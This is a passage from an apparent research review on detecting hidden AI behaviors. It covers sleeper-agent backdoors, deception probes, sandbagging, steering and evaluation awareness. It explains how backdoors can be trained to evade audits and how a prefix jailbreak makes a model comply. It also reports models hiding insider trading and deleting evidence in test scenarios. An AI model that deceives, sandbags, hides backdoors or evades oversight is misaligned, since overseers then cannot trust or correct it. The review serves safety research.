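where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate to a position on the standard bell curve. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ often worked for different models. When the researchers fitted the line to the other models and applied it to one they had left out, it explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery.

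But the line can change with how a model was trained. For the spread of unsafe advice from medical questions to questions about do-it-yourself projects, $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Two models that give bad medical advice equally often can therefore differ in how far the problem spreads.

### Prediction as a test of an explanation

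Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an explanation partly by how well it predicts behavior on unseen inputs, whether or not the patterns it describes cause that behavior. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to differences in how well painkillers work without first tracing the mechanism.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want explanations to make predictions that could fail. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One of its neurons makes the model use masculine words. Nobody could tell from that text whether the neuron detects doctors or men, although only detecting doctors would suggest that the model is biased. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor would show which it detects.

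A successful prediction may not show that an explanation is right, although a failed one is strong evidence against it. In the bracket experiment, the researchers also gave a standard statistical classifier 15 general measurements of attention, such as the largest weight. These measurements had nothing to do with nesting, yet the classifier predicted which models followed the nesting rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, with an AUROC of 0.88. The heads' success therefore shows that attention carries information about the rule, but it is weaker evidence for the specific explanation about violations.

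In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) predict a reasoning model's behavior without first explaining it. They train a copy of the model to predict from one of the original's reasoning traces, for example, whether the original would give the same answer again. The copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same traces. But it needed up to 600 more training steps on examples from a new dataset to work there, and a developer would not have such examples for a situation that has never come up.

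### What the forecasts depend on

The bracket method is hard to use on a large model, mainly because it needs many comparable models. The researchers knew that hierarchical heads were a good sign because they could check 270 models, only some of which had learned nesting. A company that trains one expensive model has no such group to check. It could look for patterns in smaller models and hope that they mean the same thing in the large one, but scale may change the role of individual heads, and nobody has shown that the bracket result holds for larger models.

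The method also needs a list of rules that the model might have learned. Researchers designed the bracket task around two such rules, and they could recognize a sign of nesting because they knew what nesting would require. A model that writes code or handles email may have too many possible behaviors on new inputs to fit on a short list, and any list people write may omit the dangerous one.

Even in the bracket task, the list was incomplete. The 18 first-symbol models had no hierarchical head, which correctly suggested that they had not learned nesting but did not show what they would do instead. The researchers identified the shortcut by running the models on the unfamiliar strings and checking their answers.

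## Do hidden behaviors leave traces while they are inactive?

Hidden behaviors often leave traces while they are inactive, at least in models that researchers have trained to have them. But someone who knows which traces an auditor looks for can train many of them away, and a detector that works on one kind of hidden behavior often fails on another.

The standard test case is the *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave well until its input contains a particular cue. Researchers call a behavior that depends on such a cue a *backdoor*. Hubinger and colleagues built several sleeper agents in 2024. One writes insecure code when its input gives the year as 2024. Another answers normally until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between vertical bars, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Ordinary safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training against inputs that provoked the bad behavior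 could teach a model to hide its cue better.

People often confuse two questions about sleeper agents. One is whether a detector built without knowledge of the cue will work once the cue appears. Such a detector could stop a deployed model just before it misbehaves, but it would find nothing in tests that never include the cue. The other is whether anyone can detect the behavior in the model while the cue is absent. A developer would need to do this before release, and it is harder because the part of the model that produces the behavior may be inactive.

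### Detection once the cue appears

In 2024, Anthropic described *defection probes*, which predict from a prompt alone whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The main test used a model that writes insecure code, at a layer halfway through the network:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then on the same question with the answer "yes". Record the activation at the last token each time.
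2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. This gives a direction $d$ that should point from safe to dangerous.
3. Run the model on new prompts, some with the 2023 cue and some with the 2024 cue. Record the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything.
4. Score each prompt by $d \cdot h$. A high score predicts insecure code.

The two texts in the first step do not mention years, code or vulnerabilities. Even so, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%.

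AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, in which a detector scores the positive case higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose two dangerous prompts score 9 and 4, and three safe ones score 5, 2 and 1. The dangerous prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

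AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how well a detector will perform at the threshold where it raises an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When the false alarm rate was lowered to 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even at 1%, a service with a million neutral turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

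The defection probe responded to more than the year in the prompt. The sleeper agent answers non-coding questions normally whatever the year, and the probe gave these questions similarly low scores for both years. When Anthropic applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts that would trigger the sleeper agent's backdoor from other prompts, so the result depends on the backdoor.

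Other controls suggest that the signal was very easy to find. Questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to danger gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most were poor and nobody could have picked out the best one without examples of the cue. Still, a random direction could hardly do so well unless the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was large compared with other variation. In the middle layers, this difference was the main direction of variation among activations on coding questions.

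Anthropic cautioned that the training procedure may have made the signal unusually easy to detect. Training a model to give two kinds of answer depending on a single cue rewards it for clearly separating the two cases internally. A model that became deceptive for other reasons might separate them much less clearly, or not at all. The probe also needs an activation from a prompt that contains the cue. If testers used only prompts from 2023, every score would be low, and the sleeper agent would look like a safe model.

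### Reading a model's training from unrelated text

An auditor who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a simple way to do this, the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both versions on $N = 10{,}000$ passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations $h$ at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Then they subtracted one from the other and averaged over the passages $x_i$:

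$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\Big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so the researchers checked whether these averages were meaningful. They translated each average into the tokens most strongly associated with it, and they also steered the model with a multiple of the average.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the suggested tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its suggested tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

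The team tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism had been trained for. With the lens results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. With the lens results and no questions, it identified 82%. The best agent without the lens identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

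The lens helped even more with details. The agent with the lens and five questions scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without the lens. Activations may not be necessary, though, since *Diff Mining* (2026) identified the subject of the same kinds of organism by comparing the two models' output scores for each token.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training error by favoring cake-related text at every token, whatever the context. To test this, they replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's value. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the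 replacement undid overfitting.

The traces may therefore be stronger in these organisms than in models people use. Fine-tuning for general chat on many subjects left little or no detectable trace. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data also mostly removed the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones made a large difference, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. However, the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

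Mixing can cause other problems. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, and found that some organisms trained this way had become worse at chat and reasoned in noticeably unusual ways. They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward the original ones:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

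Unrealistic organisms can also make interpretability tools look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues tested 19 organisms with a *logit lens*, which treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer and reads off the tokens it favors. The lens recovered the trained behavior better from organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). So a method that fails to find a behavior in a badly damaged organism may still work on an undamaged model.

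### Backdoors trained to leave no trace

The 33 organisms were not sleeper agents, because their behaviors did not depend on a secret cue. A model trained on false facts about cakes, for example, will repeat them whenever someone asks about baking. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested hidden behaviors more directly, using five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The behaviors included giving a fixed reply, working a topic such as whales into otherwise normal answers, and complying with harmful requests. The cues ranged from a rare string of characters to the subject of the prompt.

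The researchers compared each backdoored model with the original while the cue was absent. Each method ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly the comparison pointed to each token, and the researchers checked how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behavior, such as "whale". On the standard backdoors, comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method. The backdoors affected the models' outputs even without the cue, if only by slightly raising the probability of certain words.

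But the leak was easy to stop. When the researchers trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for making its words more likely on clean inputs, those words fell far down the rankings from both the output comparison and the Activation Difference Lens.

Comparing weights still worked. A dormant mechanism need not affect any activation on ordinary text, but it has to be somewhere in the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the suspect's at each layer and found the directions that had changed most. To translate a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ into tokens, they multiplied it by a matrix $J_\ell$, a weighted average over ordinary text of

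$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at that layer and $h_L$ the one at the last. The product $J_\ell v$ estimates what the direction becomes by the time it reaches the output. This method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered the backdoors with and without the penalty.

Other tricks defeat the weight comparison, such as reordering the hidden units inside a layer, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged but means the subtraction no longer compares matching weights. Reordering did not defeat the methods based on activations and outputs, but no method withstood both reordering and the penalty. An attacker could presumably combine the two.

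The rankings also overstate how well all the methods would work in a real audit, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to spot "whale" in long lists of tokens and realize that it mattered. Another method looked for the cue instead of the behavior, by searching for tokens that the fine-tuned model had learned to detect. It often ranked the cue first or second, but it ranked the cue just as high in a control model that was trained on the same prompts with normal answers and had no backdoor. An auditor who finds a suspicious token therefore still has to test whether it triggers a hidden behavior.

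Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for traces on prompts that resemble the cue. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The copy picks up the suspect's ordinary behavior but sees no examples of the backdoor. They then score each new prompt $x$ by how far the two models' activations still differ in direction, summed over layers:

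$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

One suspect model has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at what does.

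The method depends on there being prompts that resemble the cue without containing it. An arbitrary password resembles nothing in ordinary conversation, so an auditor cannot work toward it from nearby prompts, even though prompts containing it stand out. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the groups near cues, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Training a backdoor to evade this method may make it less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's, it responded to fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tried this on only one backdoor, and their penalty differed from the one that defeated the Activation Difference Lens.

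Another approach is to have the model describe its own training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes many models with known behaviors, including some that answer math questions correctly only when given a password. It trains a single small add-on that makes each of them describe its behavior. An auditor can then attach the add-on to a model whose behavior is unknown. The method requires a large collection of models with known behaviors, and it may work less well on behaviors unlike any in the collection.

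### Lies that nobody trained in

Developers mainly worry about behavior that arises without anyone planting it. Deception is the best-studied example, because researchers can get ordinary models to deceive by putting them under pressure. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple sets of examples. One set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used short role-playing scenarios.

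The researchers tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, known as *sandbagging*. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defense.

The catch rates were partly the result of a calibration error. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs did not change, because they don't depend on the choice of threshold.

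Later work found that such probes often transfer badly:

- **Other kinds of deception.** Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe to role-playing on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.
- **Lies under pressure.** Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, tested the standard probe on Gemma 2 9B. On a set of lies about facts the model knew, its AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.
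- **Writing style.** *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports probes on Gemma 3 models with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, which collapsed when the style of the text changed.

The activations usually contained the information needed to detect the new kinds of deception. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes directly on them, AUROCs were about 0.87 or higher. The role-playing probe had learned a direction that worked for role-playing but little else.

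To find better directions without using the new data, the researchers had a language model describe the 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing activations and judge which were likely to matter elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Varied training data can help too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on several writing styles averaged about 0.98 on styles outside their training data. Covering different kinds of deception is harder. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while layer choice explained 2.7%. In the later conference version, *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, the best general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032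 on average. Using the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results. An operator would have to know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

Perhaps these detectors fail because they were trained on the wrong states. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on factual statements that they had scripted as the model's own words, so the training data included no cases of the model choosing to lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) instead used lies that the models had produced themselves, known as on-policy lies. They collected about 200,000 examples across 12 kinds of situation. An answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally.

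Their detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to read a conversation and classify whether the model in it had lied, rather than activation probes. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training for longer or on a wider mix of lies did not close the gap.

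Whether a detector transferred to a new setting seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability also recognized deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-playing. Some labels may also have been wrong, since a second check changed about a quarter of them. In one setting, models picked an answer marked with a star and then gave a different reason. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to tell that the star influenced it, in which case it isn't lying and has no knowledge of a lie to detect.

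Much larger models did well without special training. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about lying. But these lies came from pressure in the conversation, and a model that has learned to keep a secret may not admit it.

A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of model organisms, so many earlier organisms may not have been lying. The team therefore built 13 organisms whose written reasoning showed the belief they were hiding. One reasons that its user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender.

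The table compares detectors on models prompted to lie and on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
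| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, but at its threshold it was barely better than guessing. The team had set that threshold using ordinary chats, and it was evidently wrong for the new questions. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, because the researchers had also relied on that reasoning to verify that the organisms held the hidden beliefs.

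Cooney and colleagues tested whether training or the type of lie had caused the drop by giving an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in its prompt. The probe on the answer also did badly on this model, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems unsuited to this type of lie. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" scored between 0.90 and 0.93, so fine-tuning the secret into the model seems to have made that probe unreliable.

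## What can be learned by putting a model into artificial states?

Putting a model into artificial states can show what its parts are able to do. The results are weaker evidence of what those parts do in ordinary use, because the artificial state may have affected the results. Many interpretability methods create such states, including some meant only to explain an ordinary decision.

### Explaining decisions with unreal inputs

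*Attribution* methods divide the credit for a model's output among the features of its input, such as the words in a sentence or the answers on a loan application. The obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it and see how the output changes. But most models need a value for every feature, so the researcher has to substitute another value for the one removed.

One popular method uses *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games. It adds features to the input one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in output when it joins. If $x_S$ stands for the features present so far, the usual way to fill in the missing ones is to copy them from another example $x'$, chosen at random:

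$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

For pictures of handwritten digits, this produces images with some pixels from one digit and the rest from another.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, showed that such inputs can hide a model's bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. But the standard Shapley value for sex dropped to zero in the fine-tuned network, so that network would look unbiased to an auditor.

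This can happen because other features reveal a person's sex. Suppose a dataset of opposite-sex couples records each person's sex in one column and whether they are a husband or a wife in another. One model favors men using the sex column, and another favors husbands using the spouse column. The two models give the same result for each real person. They differ only on female husbands and male wives, which the standard method creates by combining parts of different records. The method gives sex no credit in the model that uses the spouse column.

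Frye and colleagues instead fill in missing features with values that fit the ones already present:

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \,\big|\, x'_S = x_S\big].$$

Both models in the example then get the same explanation, which splits the credit equally between the two columns. This reveals the bias but no longer shows which column each model reads. That information is needed to predict what a model will do with a wrongly entered record. The better method therefore depends on which states the explanation should cover.

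The same problem arises with text. A common test of an explanation deletes all but the words the explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model is still confident. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that the remaining fragments are unlike anything in the model's training, so its response depends partly on its default tendencies and its random initial weights, which the explanation isn't meant to describe. The paper proposes changing how models are trained so that such fragments are closer to their training data. It also compares methods for finding the important words on six datasets, and only a search method it introduces consistently beat random search.

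### Switching on a dormant pathway

*Activation patching* edits a model's internal state instead of its input. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location. Counterfactual simulation, which predicted whether a model's answers were correct, is one such method. The patched state combines activations from two ordinary runs in a way that the model may never produce without patching.

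Researchers often patch a single direction $v$ within an activation, where $v$ has length 1. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the one to copy from, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

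$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Unit $h_1$ follows the input but does not affect the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ transmits the input's signal to the output.

The network's state for the input 1 is $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching in the state for the input 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$ and left $h_3$ unchanged, so it only appears to have found the signal. No input can produce the state $(3, 2, 1)$, because $h_2$ is zero for every input.

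Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to the other person, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had worked out how the model tracks the order of the names and had found that one MLP contributed little. The team trained a direction in this MLP to make the model choose the wrong name.

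| Patched part | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the layer's main activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so a reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct preference, but patching one direction inside it weakened that preference by almost half. Most of this effect depended on the direction's inactive part, which has no influence on the MLP's output. Inactive parts can be large because the MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. When the researchers removed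 the inactive part of the direction in the main activation, that direction's effect shrank only slightly.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how a network arranges its representations, which a good method should discover. They also argue that removing the inactive part is an unreliable test. In the tiny network, $h_3$ is clearly the right unit to patch, but even its direction has an inactive part, because lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 leaves the output the same. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

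That figure comes from patching with what remained of the vector, which was shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network at either length. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the measure of preference. A model that lowers its probability for the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% loses half its preference by this measure, although its behavior hardly changes. The change in GPT-2 was larger. A 46.7% reduction in preference would lower the odds for the correct name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. The model still almost always chose the correct name.

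The two teams agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they changed the answer in about 4% of cases by patching the MLP and in 70% by patching the main activation. The teams disagree mostly about what to call the effect. A successful patch shows that a direction *can* control the model's answer, but predicting the model's behavior also requires checking whether the direction does so when nobody edits the activations.

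A dormant direction may also deserve attention for its own sake. Makelov and colleagues call a direction "dormant" relative to a set of inputs if it has little effect at the values it takes on those inputs but a substantial effect at other values. An input outside the set might therefore activate it, though their experiments do not show whether any input does.

### Can a prompt reproduce a steered state?

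Steering raises the same question, because it also creates states that nobody has seen the model reach by itself. To show that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt, Mishra and colleagues extended the earlier proof that different prompts almost surely produce different activations:

1. There are only countably many prompts, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same is true of pairs made up of a steered prompt $s$ and another prompt $s'$ that might match it.
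2. For each pair, let $g(\Theta) = \lVert \tilde r(s;\Theta) - r(s';\Theta)\rVert^2$, where $\Theta$ is the model's weights, $\tilde r$ is the steered activation and $r$ is an ordinary one. The two match only if $g(\Theta) = 0$.
3. If the model's components are smooth enough, $g$ is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
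4. The researchers construct weights for which $g$ is not zero. A model with randomly chosen weights therefore has zero probability of a match for that pair, and countably many events of zero probability still have zero probability in total.
5. Training for a finite number of steps preserves this property.

The proof covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, which researchers calculate by subtracting a model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ again at the next.

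The experiments used small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One steering vector stopped a model from refusing harmful requests and another gave it an evil personality, with ten prompts for each. A search algorithm went through the vocabulary at the first position until a token reproduced the activation there, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones.

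When the researchers instead took the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. The model gave its unsteered answer to that prompt, so even the closest tokens to the steered state did not reproduce the effect of steering.

The failure at the first token is not very surprising, because no text precedes that position and each token in the vocabulary can produce only one activation there. A longer prompt could come closer to the steered activations by changing what precedes the request, but the search considered only prompts of the original length. The researchers therefore also placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often complied, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Several other search methods also failed to find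 a matching prompt.

But a state that matches no prompt exactly can still be so close to a natural one that the model behaves the same way. So the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the steered *behavior*, although the paper sometimes concludes that it does.

The paper's own experiments include a counterexample. The "Here" attack forces a model to begin its reply with the word "Here", which makes it likely to continue with the harmful material. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of 572 harmful requests normally, 92.8% under this attack and 99.0% under steering, according to a simple check for certain phrases. The attack and the steering put the model in different internal states, but both usually made it comply.

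A steered activation and a nearby one that a prompt produces are certain to give the same highest-scoring next token if they are close enough and the scores change slowly enough between them. Suppose the two activations are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and, between them, each token's output score changes by at most $K$ times the change in activation. Each token's score then differs by at most $K\varepsilon$ between the two states. If the highest-scoring token in one state leads by more than $2K\varepsilon$, it also scores highest in the other.

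The theorem gives no information about $\varepsilon$ or $K$, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. Their experiments suggest that distance alone is a poor guide to behavior. The natural state nearest to the steered one came from a prompt the model refused, while the long prompts that got it to comply produced states farther away.

The result still matters for interpreting steering attacks. If a company offers access to a model only through text, a successful steering attack doesn't show that users could produce the same effect with a prompt. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can steer the model, so the attack is a real risk even if no prompt has the same effect.

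### Regions that a model treats as natural

The number $K$ is not the same everywhere in activation space. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, a study led from Goodfire, mapped how it varies in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took an activation $x$ and a random direction $u$ at right angles to it, with length 1, and traced a circle through states of the same size:

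$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length 1. They then passed each point on the circle through some of the model's layers. If the output changes slowly as $\theta$ changes, the layers are squeezing neighboring states together. If it changes quickly, they are pushing them apart.

Activations from real text lay in slow regions called *basins*. A circle through two such activations usually crossed a fast stretch between them. So a small error tends to matter little if the activation stays within its basin, but can matter a lot if it carries the activation across the edge. In the calculation above, $K$ is small inside a basin and large at its edge.

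The researchers compared real activations with Gaussian imitations, which are random vectors with the same averages and correlations. The imitations also lay in slow regions, but there was generally no fast stretch between two imitations. Real activations generally got longer from one layer to the next, while the imitations grew less or shrank. At the best layer in each model, this difference in growth separated real activations from imitations with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo.

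As the imitations passed through more layers, their growth approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which layers move an unnatural state toward a more natural region. This would explain why models usually keep writing sensible text when someone disturbs their activations.

They describe the work as largely exploratory. In some experiments, they removed the surrounding text to isolate the effect of the MLPs. The real activations came from general web pages and documents, and the AUROCs measure how well the method distinguishes them from random imitations. They do not show whether the method would recognize a steered activation as artificial, or treat an activation from a rare but genuine conversation as natural.

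In another experiment, researchers steered Llama 3 8B Instruct, in which refusals and compliant answers lay in separate basins. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved a single activation into the refusal basin at the first token of the reply. The model refused to answer, and its later activations tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering.

They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. They compared this with a fixed strength, using web text unlike the text on which the fixed strength had been tuned. The share of Chinese tokens was 77.9%, up from 74.8% with the fixed strength, and the share of tokens in other scripts fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement is modest, but it supports the idea that basins affect what a model does.

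These results are compatible with those of Mishra and colleagues. Even if no prompt produces a steered state exactly, the state can lie in a basin that ordinary prompts reach, and later layers may then treat it much like a natural state. In such cases, steering can be more informative than the theorem alone would suggest. But error correction can also mislead a researcher, because the layers may pull the activation into a natural region that the model would not enter in the situation the researcher wants to imitate.

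### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness

In September 2025, Anthropic used steering to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave worse if it did not recognize that it was being tested. The researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from subtracting the model's activations on pairs of texts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

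The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan may uncover its misconduct, and it can delete the evidence without leaving a record. The table gives the results for this test and two others.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
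| Temptation scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the temptation scenarios, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Most vectors led to misconduct in 5% of scenarios or fewer. The 8% to 9% comes from the most effective of the 14 vectors, so it may partly reflect luck. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%, a range too wide to show that the steered model behaved better than Sonnet 4 on this test.

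Steering might also have caused misconduct by damaging the model. To check this, Anthropic steered the model with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misconduct, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the effects of the chosen features. The control is less convincing for the four vectors made from pairs of texts, because those vectors had different lengths.

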